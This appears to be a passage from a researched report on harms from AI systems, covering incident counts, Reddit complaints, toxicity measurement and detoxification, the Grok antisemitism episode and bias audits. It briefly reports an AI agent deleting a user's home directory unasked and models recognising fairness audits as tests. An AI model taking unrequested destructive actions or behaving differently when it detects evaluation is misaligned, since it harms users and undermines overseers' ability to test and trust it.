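The team did not record which company developed or deployed each system, so the recommendation on separate duties comes from other research. The case for the consent checks is stronger because sexualised depictions and sexual exploitation account for 447 incidents, a third of the total, and many of the children had no part in making the images.

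### Complaints on Reddit

Incident databases mostly contain events that a journalist, lawyer or regulator found worth writing about. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, looked instead at what people complain about unprompted. The team, most of whom work at Google, took 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and had a language model pick out the 575,000 about harm from AI. The model then sorted these into 12 categories, and a post could belong to several.

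The model labelled 45% of the posts as user frustration, which covers minor inconveniences such as slow responses and subscription limits. Hallucinations and other inaccuracies came next with 16%. Psychological distress, technical failures, and complaints about moderation and account bans each made up about 14%, and privacy 13%. Misleading content, including deepfakes, made up 8%, and cybersecurity about 2.5%. Rowe and colleagues did not record whether anyone intended the harm, but the subjects most closely associated with attackers made up a small part of the total.

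More than 70% of the Reddit posts described harm to the person writing, whereas most of the incidents that Li and colleagues studied harmed people who had not used the system. Both results are believable because people go to Reddit to describe their own troubles, while a newspaper is more likely to report a faked video of a politician than a chatbot that stopped following someone's instructions. Neither source can establish whether users or outsiders suffer most of the harm from AI.

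The posts also reveal harms that experts had overlooked. About 8,500 described grief over a chatbot companion that a company had changed or withdrawn. Rowe and colleagues found no equivalent of this harm in any of the expert lists they reviewed. The number of these posts jumped in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced its model GPT-4o with GPT-5, and again in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o for good. Other users described AI agents, which carry out computer tasks by themselves, doing things nobody had asked for, in one case deleting a user's entire home directory.

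The 575,000 figure overestimates the number of relevant posts. The team set the filter to catch as much as possible, and when two researchers checked 50 of the posts it kept, only 70% described a harm from AI. If that sample is typical, about 170,000 of the posts don't describe one. Reddit's users are also disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated, so the posts provide little evidence about harms to other people, such as an elderly woman in Brazil who received bad medical advice.

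### How a harm gets into the record

A harm reaches an incident database only if someone notices it, recognises that AI was involved, records it and tells somebody else. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes these steps as a series of filters, each of which removes some cases. A shocking reply from an American chatbot will probably be recorded if it spreads on social media, but a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English probably won't be, because each applicant sees only their own rejection.

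Companies are well placed to fill these gaps but rarely do. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with what the companies involved had told investors in filings to the US securities regulator. The companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. Their general warnings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the news media. Companies must warn investors about what could cost them money, but harm to other people often costs them nothing.

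Slow harms are especially likely to be missing from the records, because the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC both define an incident as a single event. A person who gradually loses the ability to write without a chatbot has no single event to report. Li and colleagues suggest that such harms may fall largely on users. These harms are also mostly inadvertent, so the databases probably understate both inadvertent harm and harm to users. Some malicious harm also goes unrecorded, since the victim of a phishing email usually cannot tell whether a model wrote it.

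Sensational cases have the opposite problem, because the OECD's monitor can count them repeatedly. It groups articles within a four-day window, so a follow-up article a month later may count as a new incident. It also picks up general articles about a trend. When Mengesha and colleagues searched it for American cases from 2025 involving chatbots and self-harm, they found 77 matches, of which three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles. Jiao and colleagues took 1,143 of their 1,331 incidents from this monitor. They removed duplicates too, but warn that related events may still appear separately.

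Reporting also changes over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that people report more incidents when AI attracts more attention, and that individual incidents may get less coverage once AI becomes routine. TIME noted that reports of AI-generated misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025, while reports of harm from people's interactions with chatbots rose. This shift may reflect a change in the harms or in what journalists cover.

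### Why the counts do not give a rate

Incident records can show that a harm has occurred and often give a minimum number of cases. Estimating a user's risk also requires knowing how many cases went unrecorded and how many people used the system. According to Mengesha and colleagues, a raw count combines how willing people are to report harm, how much the system is used, and how often each use leads to harm. A rising count could reflect a change in any of these.

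One study examined how often chatbots encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, when American users sought support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The AI Incident Database contained two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Only six of the 12 concerned an individual person, and the others were safety tests or general reports.

The researchers then estimated the true numbers from OpenAI's published figures and data on how many people use chatbots. They estimated that there were about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024, of which 2.4 million had inadequate responses, and 12 million in 2025, of which 4 million did. On these estimates, the number of inadequate responses rose by two thirds, but their share of conversations fell from 60% to 33%. Someone who looked only at the database would have concluded that chatbots were becoming more dangerous, even though the average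 conversation was probably becoming safer.

The estimate is rough. Mengesha and colleagues applied OpenAI's figures to every company's chatbots. Those figures came from tests on deliberately difficult conversations, so the true share of bad responses may have been much lower. They gave only a 59% probability that use had grown while the rate of harm fell. Nobody knows how many of the people who received a bad response went on to hurt themselves.

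Even this kind of estimate often fails for malicious use. Mengesha and colleagues could not determine a trend for AI-assisted cyberattacks or deepfake scams, because attackers do not disclose their attempts and their failures go unreported. The Reddit posts cannot be used to calculate a rate either, because Rowe and colleagues deliberately chose the 1,000 forums where complaints about AI were most common, and an angry user can post about the same problem many times.

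## Toxic output and the attempts to train it away

Experiments can show how often a model insults people, which incident records can't. Researchers have a model write thousands of sentences, then count the toxic ones. They use the same counts to compare remedies, from cleaning the training text to correcting the model's choice of words as it writes.

### Why an accurate model writes abuse

In pretraining, a model reads the beginning of a text and gives every possible next word a probability. (Strictly, models work with tokens, which are words or parts of words.) The training algorithm then takes the probability that the model gave to the word that really came next and calculates a loss:

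loss = −log P(next word | preceding words)

The loss is zero if the model gave the right word a probability of 1, and it grows as that probability falls. The algorithm adjusts the weights to minimize the average loss over the training text.

Suppose that an insult follows the words "my neighbour is a" 3% of the time in the training text. If the model gives insults a probability of 3%, its average loss for predicting whether an insult comes next is 0.135, using natural logarithms. If it gives them only 0.1%, the average rises to 0.208, because the loss is very high whenever an insult does appear. The average loss is lowest at 3%, so training pushes the model towards the rate of insults in the text, just as it would for compliments.

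Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) estimated in *RealToxicityPrompts* that 4.3% of the documents in GPT-2's training text were toxic, even though OpenAI had excluded links from a list of offensive Reddit forums. At least 40,000 of the documents were pages shared on The_Donald, a forum to which Reddit later restricted access.

### Measuring toxicity

To score so much text, Gehman and colleagues used Perspective API, an automatic classifier that Google's Jigsaw unit built for moderating online comments. It defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. Its score, from 0 to 1, estimates the probability that a text is toxic, and the researchers counted scores of 0.5 or higher as toxic.

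RealToxicityPrompts took 100,000 sentences from the web, 25,000 from each quarter of a toxicity scale, and cut each sentence in half. A model then completed each opening 25 times, using up to 20 tokens each time. GPT-3 wrote at least one toxic continuation for 87% of the toxic openings and 50% of the harmless ones. Some of the riskiest harmless openings ended in a quotation mark or in a phrase such as "full of".

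The 50% figure is the chance of at least one toxic output in 25 attempts, not the share of GPT-3's sentences that were toxic. If every harmless opening carried the same risk, a model would reach 50% by writing something toxic just under 3% of the time. The models tested had also only been pretrained, without the preference training that chatbots now receive.

The classifier makes mistakes too. Three of the researchers judged 100 web documents and 100 texts by GPT-2, and agreed with Perspective on 88% of the web documents and 80% of the GPT-2 texts. Gehman and colleagues warned that such classifiers overestimate the toxicity of sentences like "I'm a gay man" and of text in African-American English.

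Researchers have nevertheless kept using both the prompts and the classifier. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) applies them to models that reason at length before answering. But Jigsaw is shutting down the classifier on 31 December 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Researchers who test a new model in 2027 will have to use a different one, and their scores won't be directly comparable with the older scores.

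### Filtering the training text

If a model learns abuse from its training text, the obvious remedy is to remove the abuse before training. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) tried this at DeepMind in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*. They used Perspective to score a large web collection for toxicity, removed every document above a chosen score, and trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on the rest. The table shows how often each model wrote at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts.

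| Highest score allowed | Documents kept | Harmless openings | Toxic openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100% | 44% | 87% |
| 0.2 | 85% | 28% | 63% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 20% | 56% |
| 0.05 | 22% | 17% | 41% |

Filtering clearly reduced toxic output, which confirms that the training text is one cause of it. But even a model trained on only the cleanest fifth of the documents often continued a toxic opening with more toxic text. It also predicted text in general only about as well as an unfiltered model with a third as many parameters.

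Welbl and colleagues got better results on this test without retraining the model on filtered text, by using a second classifier to check its output. The model wrote up to four continuations and returned the first one that the classifier rated as very safe, or the safest of the four if none qualified. This lowered the figures to 5% for harmless openings and 31% for toxic ones. Adding the strictest training filter lowered them to 1% and 8%.

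### Fine-tuning on a few good answers

Developers can also train a pretrained model further on better text. When Gehman and colleagues did this to GPT-2 with about 150,000 non-toxic web documents, its toxicity figure for harmless openings fell from 48% to 23%. Blocking a list of swearwords and slurs reduced it only to 43%.

In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, Solaiman and Dennison (2021) of OpenAI needed far fewer examples. They chose eight sensitive subjects and wrote down how the model should treat each one. They prepared 80 questions, and a professional writer wrote answers of 40 to 340 words. Seventy questions covered broad subjects such as history and technology, and ten covered subjects on which GPT-3 had done badly. One of these was "What makes a person beautiful?", and the answer explained that standards of beauty differ between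 people, cultures and generations.

GPT-3 models fine-tuned on these answers had lower toxicity scores than the originals, and human raters found that their output matched the intended positions better. The largest model improved most, and on most tests of general ability it scored within 1% of the original. Models fine-tuned on extracts from books and Wikipedia improved less, so training on well-written text did not fully explain the improvement.

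The test had only five questions on each of the eight subjects, so it could not show how the model behaved elsewhere. Fine-tuning also replaced some prejudices with others. For example, the word the largest model most often produced to describe Muslims changed from "Brotherhood" to "Heterosexual". Solaiman and Dennison acknowledged that they had written the positions from an American point of view, and that other cultures would need other answers. Adapting the method to other cultures is practical because it needs only 80 examples, but someone still has to decide whose views should represent each culture.

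### Steering the choice of words

A third approach leaves the weights untouched and changes the probabilities while the model is writing. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, fine-tuned two extra models on public comments that people had labelled for toxicity. The "expert" learned from the non-toxic comments and the "anti-expert" from the toxic ones. For each possible next word w, the method combines the original model's probability P with the expert's probability P⁺ and the anti-expert's P⁻:

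new P(w) ∝ P(w) × (P⁺(w) / P⁻(w))^α

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so after multiplying, one divides each product by the sum of all the products to make the new probabilities add up to 1. The number α sets the strength of the correction, and Liu and colleagues used 2.

Imagine a vocabulary of three words and the opening "The new neighbours are". The probabilities below are invented.

| Next word | P | P⁺ | P⁻ | (P⁺ / P⁻)² | Product | New probability |
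|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| friendly | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 4 | 2.0000 | 86.5% |
| noisy | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.3000 | 13.0% |
| scum | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.0625 | 0.0125 | 0.5% |

The probability of the insult drops from 20% to 0.5%. The probability of "noisy" also falls by more than half, although the expert and the anti-expert gave it the same probability, because the probability of "friendly" rises so much. A strong correction can therefore make harmless words less likely too.

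With this method, the share of harmless openings that GPT-2 continued with something toxic at least once in 25 attempts fell from 52% to 13%. Using the non-toxic expert alone lowered the share only to 46%, so the contrast between the models matters more than the expert itself. About 650 toxic comments were enough for a substantial reduction. The method also worked on a small version of GPT-3 that the researchers could reach only through OpenAI's paid service, so a deployer could use it without having the model's weights.

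The corrected text was somewhat less predictable to a larger model, which can indicate less natural writing, but human raters judged it to be as fluent as the original. The benefit also varies between models. *UniDetox* (2025) reports that DExperts performed poorly on one 6.7-billion-parameter model and better on two others of similar size.

### The cost to minority dialects

All these remedies depend on a person or program deciding which text is toxic. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, examined what happens when those decisions are biased. They applied several detoxification methods to GPT-2 and measured its perplexity on harmless tweets. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if choosing among 20 equally likely words.

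One method, which adjusts the network's internal activity using a toxicity classifier, multiplied the perplexity of tweets in the English typical of white Americans by 2.1, and that of tweets that mentioned a minority, with words such as "gay" or "Muslim", by 4.3. In the original model, perplexity was already about three times as high for tweets in African-American English as for equivalent tweets in white American English, and another method raised that ratio to almost 400 at its strongest setting. Human raters also noticed the difference. The detoxified models tended to change the subject when an opening was in African-American English, and some of their replies were nonsense.

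Filtering the training text had a similar effect at DeepMind. Before filtering, the model predicted Wikipedia sentences about actresses and male actors equally well. Filtering made it worse at both, but more so for actresses. Welbl and colleagues also found that performance fell more on text about ethnic minorities than on text about European Americans, and more on tweets in African-American English than on tweets in white American English.

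Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labelled comments, for two reasons. Paid labellers are often unfamiliar with African-American English and mistake it for abuse. Much real abuse is also aimed at minorities, so the word "gay" appears in many toxic comments. A classifier trained on these labels learns to treat the dialect and the identity words as signs of toxicity. In the DExperts formula, an anti-expert trained on many insults containing "gay" gives the word a high P⁻, so its new probability falls even in a harmless sentence. Xu and colleagues did not test DExperts, but it used the same collection of comments, so it may well have the same fault.

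The same mistake distorts measurements of toxicity. In the strictest of DeepMind's filtered models, 30% of the outputs that Perspective flagged contained the word "gay". People judged most of the highest-scoring outputs from strongly detoxified models to be harmless. Some of the toxicity that seems to remain after treatment is therefore classifier error, and lowering the score further may only teach the model to avoid mentioning gay people.

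This harms people who did nothing wrong. Speakers of African-American English may have to change how they write before a chatbot understands them. Xu and colleagues mention Microsoft's chatbot Zo, which would discuss Christianity but not Islam.

One reply is that the labels are at fault and can be improved. Developers can tell labellers which dialect they are reading or ask more detailed questions, though this costs more. Welbl and colleagues likewise argue that less biased classifiers could avoid the trade-off. They also think that a model, which belongs to no social group, should not normally use slurs that a group has reclaimed. That is a reasonable limit on what a model writes, but the model should still be able to understand its users.

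Detoxification makes language models worse at processing African-American English, but it probably also reduces the insults that speakers of the dialect receive. When human raters judged replies to prompts in the dialect, the average toxicity score fell from 0.11 to 0.02 with the strictest filter. The sample was small, with 100 replies for each model and dialect.

Five years later, better classifiers have not solved the problem. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested four filters for training text and three recent guardrails, which are models that check requests and replies. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, Alibaba's guardrail rejected 68% of those mentioning transgender people and 44% of those mentioning people who are not transgender. The guardrails agreed most closely with the crudest filter, a list of sexual words.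 Thousands of sentences that one guardrail classified as toxic or demeaning passed all four filters.

Two linguistics students also read 500 of the sentences. They would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged and 91.3% of those the guardrails flagged. These figures probably exaggerate the error rate, because Stranisci and colleagues deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed. Two students are also too few to represent the public.

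### Whether to keep some toxic text

According to *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), most developers still remove a small amount of harmful text with simple filters that block particular web addresses or explicit profanity. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a typical recent approach, which combines removing sexual and personal material before pretraining with separate safety training afterwards.

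Filtering works well against specialised knowledge. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested this by removing medical content from the training text. Removing individual tokens did less damage to other abilities than removing whole documents. For their largest model, the filter hindered learning medicine as much as cutting the computing power used for it by a factor of 7,000.

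Toxicity is harder to filter out than dangerous biological knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) contrasts its success in removing such knowledge with two studies of toxic and otherwise harmful text. In those studies, models trained on filtered text and then given safety training were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. A possible reason is that a model must be able to recognise abuse to avoid it. An insult also requires no specialist knowledge, so a model can probably put one together from ordinary words.

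In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this idea by adding toxic text to the training data. They trained billion-parameter models on the same clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They then applied several treatments, prompted the models with openings from a test about 13 social groups, and used Perspective to score the output for toxicity from 0 to 100.

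| Treatment after pretraining | Clean text only | With 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The forum text made the model more toxic before steering, but easier to correct with it. Steering means finding the parts of the network whose activity best separates toxic from harmless text, and shifting that activity in the harmless direction as the model writes. If a model has seen little abuse, its internal representation of toxicity overlaps with unrelated ideas, so suppressing toxicity disturbs those ideas too. More examples make the representation more distinct. When forum text made up more than 10% of the training data, however, the steered models became more toxic again.

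The result is a good reason not to assume that cleaner training text makes a safer chatbot, but it is weaker support for adding abusive text to a commercial model's training data. The models were small, ordinary fine-tuning gained very little, and strong steering noticeably damaged the model's ability to predict normal text. Anyone who downloaded such a model could also run the more toxic version by leaving out the steering.

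Broader research on data quality also weakens the case for strict filtering. Mohri and Duchi (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, found that large, sufficiently trained models tolerate poor text and even benefit from some of it. But their finding is about the models' capabilities, and poor text isn't necessarily abusive.

### How toxic chatbots are in ordinary use

*Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models mostly gave harmless replies to harmless prompts but were still highly likely to give toxic replies to toxic ones. Models with explicit safety fine-tuning did better.

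Real conversations show a similar pattern. For *ShareChat* (2025), Yan, Nguyen and colleagues collected 142,808 conversations that users of five chatbots had shared publicly between April 2023 and October 2025. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 3.2% of the chatbots' messages. The share was 1.8% for Perplexity, 2.9% for ChatGPT, 3.7% for Gemini and 6.3% for Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI. All five chatbots were more toxic in conversations where users were more toxic.

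These percentages are rough. A second classifier, Detoxify, flagged only 1.6% of the chatbots' messages, even though the researchers set it to flag anything that scored above 0.1. It flagged 6.4% of messages from Anthropic's Claude, twice as many as OpenAI's tool did, but there were only 946 Claude conversations. A flagged message may also be a scene from a thriller the user requested. And people choose which conversations to share, so these figures don't measure how often chatbots abuse the public at large.

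### Making rare outputs rarer

Safety training makes toxic replies rare without eliminating them, and testers have trouble finding the ones that remain. If a model produces a particular bad reply once in a million replies, a tester who reads 10,000 has about a 1% chance of seeing it, but a popular chatbot will still produce it regularly. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about safety training in general.

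Some researchers try to estimate the risk of rare failures before they happen. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measured how likely each test question was to produce a bad answer. The highest of these probabilities rose predictably as the number of questions grew, so the researchers could forecast failures at up to 1,000 times the number of questions they had tested.

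The risk of toxic output is hard to reduce because ordinary preference training runs out of toxic examples. The algorithm can directly lower the probability only of answers the model has just written. As training succeeds, the model stops writing the worst answers, so their probability hardly falls any further.

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, therefore trained a second model to look for bad answers. It learns to produce answers in proportion to

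P(answer) × e^(−β × reward)

where P is the first model's probability and β sets how strongly a low reward counts. The second model thus concentrates on answers that are bad but that the first model might still give. The algorithm then lowers their probability in the first model, while the usual training continues.

In a small experiment, Zhao and colleagues had a model complete "This man is a" with at most two tokens, so they could calculate the exact probability of a swearword. Standard training reduced that probability quickly and then stalled, whereas the new method kept reducing it without lowering the average reward. In models of up to a billion parameters, the new method also gave a better balance between good average answers and few terrible ones. They did not test it on a model close to the size of a commercial chatbot. Each training step takes roughly twice the computing time, and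 the method produces a second model that specialises in bad answers, which the developer must keep from leaking.

### Grok in July 2025

Even a model that is rarely toxic in tests can become toxic when its deployer changes the instructions it is given. On 8 July 2025, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic comments on Musk's social network X, where users can call on it in public threads. xAI, which both develops and deploys Grok, began deleting the posts that day and said it had acted to ban hate speech before Grok posts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025).

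Days later xAI apologised and said that an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had accidentally brought back a set of old instructions, which stayed in force for 16 hours. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes the explanation at length. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* reports that one instruction read "You tell it like it is" and added that Grok was not afraid to offend the politically correct. xAI said the update had also made Grok draw on users' existing posts, including extremist ones, much as Tay had repeated what users told it. The company removed the old code and published Grok's new standing instructions.

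xAI insisted that the fault was "independent of the underlying language model", in a statement that Firstpost's *Elon Musk's AI firm issues apology after Grok chatbot praises Hitler* reproduces. This is plausible as an account of what set off the posts, but it leaves out the model's part. An instruction to be blunt does not mention Hitler, so the antisemitism must have come from what the model had learned, from the posts it was reading, or from both. Safety training that held up under a change of instructions would have prevented at least some of it.

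Newer instructions may have been to blame as well as the old ones. Czopek (2025) points out in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that xAI had deliberately told Grok over the previous weekend not to avoid politically incorrect claims. She considers both Grok's training and the material it collects likely causes.

It was also the second such failure in two months. After an update on 14 May, Grok had engaged in Holocaust denial. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" and promised that nobody would be able to change Grok's instructions without review. In the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), published by Senator Hickenlooper's office, American lawmakers asked which checks xAI had actually introduced and whether its tests before either update had given any warning.

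## Unequal treatment of social groups

A language model can treat a social group unfairly without insulting anyone. It may write stories in which Muslims are violent, suggest a lower salary for a woman than for a man with the same CV, or give worse medical answers in Zulu than in English. The stories are a representational harm, and the lower salary becomes an allocational harm if an employer follows the suggestion. Bad medical answers in Zulu can make the people who act on them ill, even though the answers may involve no prejudice.

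### How a model comes to treat groups differently

Stereotyped output comes largely from associations in the training text. *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models* (Abid, Farooqi and Zou, 2021) describes a test in which GPT-3 completed the phrase "audacious is to boldness as Muslim is to". It answered "terrorist" in 23% of test cases. When the phrase used "Jewish" instead, it answered "money" in 5%. In another test, GPT-3 continued the sentence "Two Muslims walked into a" 100 times, and 66 of the continuations contained words such as "shooting" or "kill", compared with about 14% when the sentence was about Christians. The weapons and settings varied, so GPT-3 was not simply repeating memorised headlines.

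Putting a compliment before the sentence reduced the share of violent stories, which fell to 20% with the six most effective adjectives, including "hard-working". But the compliments also changed what the stories were about. Those that followed "Muslims are luxurious", for example, were often about money.

OpenAI's later training did not eliminate the problem. In *Muslim-Violence Bias Persists in Debiased GPT Models*, Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2023) found only a weak bias in InstructGPT, but violent continuations became several times as frequent when the prompt used common Muslim names. ChatGPT showed a much stronger bias than InstructGPT with or without names.

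A model also works poorly for people whose language is scarce in its training text. More than 92% of GPT-3's training text came from English sources, according to *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026). African-American English makes up only 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major training collections, according to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), which adds that developers' filters remove a disproportionate amount of it. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) found that models tend to do better in African languages with more available text, and worst in those with very little, such as Wolof.

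Training can then exaggerate a pattern. Suppose raters choose a story with a female nurse over one with a male nurse 55% of the time. The reward model learns to score stories with female nurses a little higher. Preference training pushes the language model towards higher scores rather than towards a 55% share, so the model may make nearly every nurse a woman.

A reward model can also be less accurate when text is in a dialect. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) took pairs of answers that people had ranked, translated them into African-American English using a rule-based method, and tested whether 17 reward models still picked the better answer. Accuracy fell by four percentage points on average. When someone asked for their partner's phone PIN, one reward model correctly rated a refusal higher, but it rated an answer that gave away the PIN higher when the same question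 was in dialect.

Reward models also scored the translated answers lower than the originals, but clumsy translation may explain part of the gap. On text that people had written themselves, only six of the 17 models scored the mainstream version higher, and nine scored the African-American one higher.

### Testing with pairs

Researchers often test whether a model discriminates by running a paired audit. They give it the same CV or medical case twice and change only a sign of identity, such as the name. A consistent difference in the answers must therefore come from that sign.

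In a hypothetical test, a model reads each of 1,000 CVs twice, once under a typically White name and once under a typically Black name, and decides whom to invite to an interview.

| Decision | CVs |
|---|---|
| Invites both versions | 220 |
| Invites only the White-named version | 80 |
| Invites only the Black-named version | 20 |
| Invites neither | 680 |

The model invites 300 of the White-named candidates (30%) and 240 of the Black-named ones (24%). The gap is six percentage points, and the ratio of the selection rates is 24 / 30 = 0.8. American employment regulators use a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, under which a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination, so this model only just passes.

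The name appears to have changed the decision on 100 CVs, but some of those changes may be due to chance, because models sometimes give different answers to the same prompt. Chance should favour each group about equally often, but the White-named version was favoured 80 times and the Black-named version 20. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, recommend that auditors also repeat prompts unchanged and report how often the answer differs.

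Real applicants do not come in identical pairs, and when they differ, definitions of fairness can conflict. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply for engineering jobs, and that 50 of the men and 20 of the women are qualified. A perfect screening system would select those 70 people. It would satisfy equal opportunity, because every qualified applicant would succeed, whatever their sex. But it would fail demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates, because it would select 50% of the men and 20% of the women, a ratio of 0.4.

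An employer could achieve parity by selecting 35 people from each group, but it would have to turn down 15 qualified men and accept 15 unqualified women. A qualified man's chance of selection would fall to 70%, while a qualified woman's would stay at 100%. An employer that selects anyone can meet both criteria only by accepting some unqualified women. For example, it could take all 70 qualified applicants and 30 unqualified women, which is half of each group, but it would then turn down every unqualified man. The criteria therefore conflict whenever an employer wants only qualified people and the groups differ in how many members are qualified. A better model would not remove this conflict. A paired audit avoids it because both versions of a candidate are equally qualified, but for the same reason it cannot show whether the model's standard for "qualified" is fair.

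### Prejudice against a dialect

A model can discriminate even when nobody mentions race. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 models on tweets in African-American English, such as one beginning "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and tweets in standard American English. Some of the tweets were translations of each other. The paper compared the adjectives, jobs and court verdicts that the models predicted for the writers.

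The models linked the dialect with words such as "lazy", "dirty" and "rude", and with jobs such as cook or guard rather than professor or economist. In imaginary criminal trials where a tweet was the only evidence, they convicted 68.7% of the defendants who wrote in the dialect and 62.1% of the others. Among defendants guilty of murder, they sentenced 27.7% of those who wrote in the dialect to death rather than life in prison, compared with 22.8% of the others.

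When the researchers asked about African Americans by name, GPT-4's strongest associations included "intelligent" and "ambitious". To see whether preference training explained the contrast, they compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which had been trained this way. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average favourability of adjectives rose from −0.2 to 1.0 for African Americans, but only from −1.1 to −1.0 for speakers of the dialect. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that developers look for open racism and remove it, but few know to look for prejudice against a dialect.

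The verdicts measure an association and don't predict real sentences, because courts don't decide cases by showing tweets to a language model. The models are also old. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested three somewhat newer ones by asking them to rate tweets on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. Tweets in the dialect still received worse ratings, and the gap grew when a model saw both versions of a tweet side by side, as it might when ranking job applicants. Naming the dialect widened the gap further, in contrast to the earlier result.

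### Hiring

Audits that use names produce very different results from those that use dialect. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) had 14 models decide whether to call back fictitious applicants for real American job postings. Each model was tested on 24,024 pairs of applicants, one with a Black name and one with a White name. GPT-3.5, released in 2023, had a callback rate 2.1 percentage points higher for White-named applicants. It called back only the White-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443. An earlier experiment with human recruiters at large American companies had found a gap of 1.6 points.

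Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear difference. On gender, GPT-3.5 favoured men, while ten of the 12 later models tested favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. Gao and colleagues think newer preference training first overcorrected the old bias and then moved towards neutrality. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not compare training methods, and only one of their models dates from 2023.

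Other audits also find a preference for women. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes a study by Rozado in which nearly all of 22 models preferred female candidates across 70 professions. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) summarises a study by An and colleagues of more than 360,000 CVs, in which models gave Black men lower scores and Black women higher ones. An audit that compared only Black with White candidates could have missed both effects, because averages can hide differences within a group.

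A model can favor women in hiring and still recommend paying them less. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports this combination, with some models recommending about 89 cents for a woman for every dollar for an equally qualified man. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, found a smaller gap in the same direction. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 CVs, covering two genders and six ethnic groups, and asked five models to estimate a salary. On average, the estimates for men were 1% to 2.8% higher than those for women, depending on the model and its instructions.

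Part of this gap came from wording. The male versions described the candidate with words such as "decisive" and the female versions with words such as "empathetic", to imitate how people often describe men and women. A smaller test used identical wording for both. A male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models when they were told to act as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one when they were told to act as a senior expert.

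The most recent models may no longer react much to names alone. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five of them, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. The models tended to rank whichever candidate came first slightly higher, and this effect was at least as large as the effect of race.

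This finding has two limitations. The test could rule out a ranking penalty of the size reported in earlier work for hiring, but it could not do so for lending or triage. The models also recognised obvious audits. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed a model four identical applications under different names and later asked what the request had been for, the model usually answered that it was a fairness test. They therefore disguised the main ranking test by mixing applications of different quality, and the models rarely recognised it as a fairness test.

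These differences are small for one applicant, but a company may run thousands of applications through the same model. According to Gao and colleagues, a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that Workday, which sells screening software to most large American companies, must face claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black, female and older applicants.

### Medical and legal advice

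In medicine, findings of unequal treatment depend on which groups and decisions researchers test. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) describes an audit in which Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 versions of the patient's background. The models were more likely to recommend scans such as CT or MRI for rich patients and no further tests for poor ones. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, they recommended mental health assessments for some groups of gay, bisexual and transgender patients six to seven times as often as for others, with no clinical reason for the difference.

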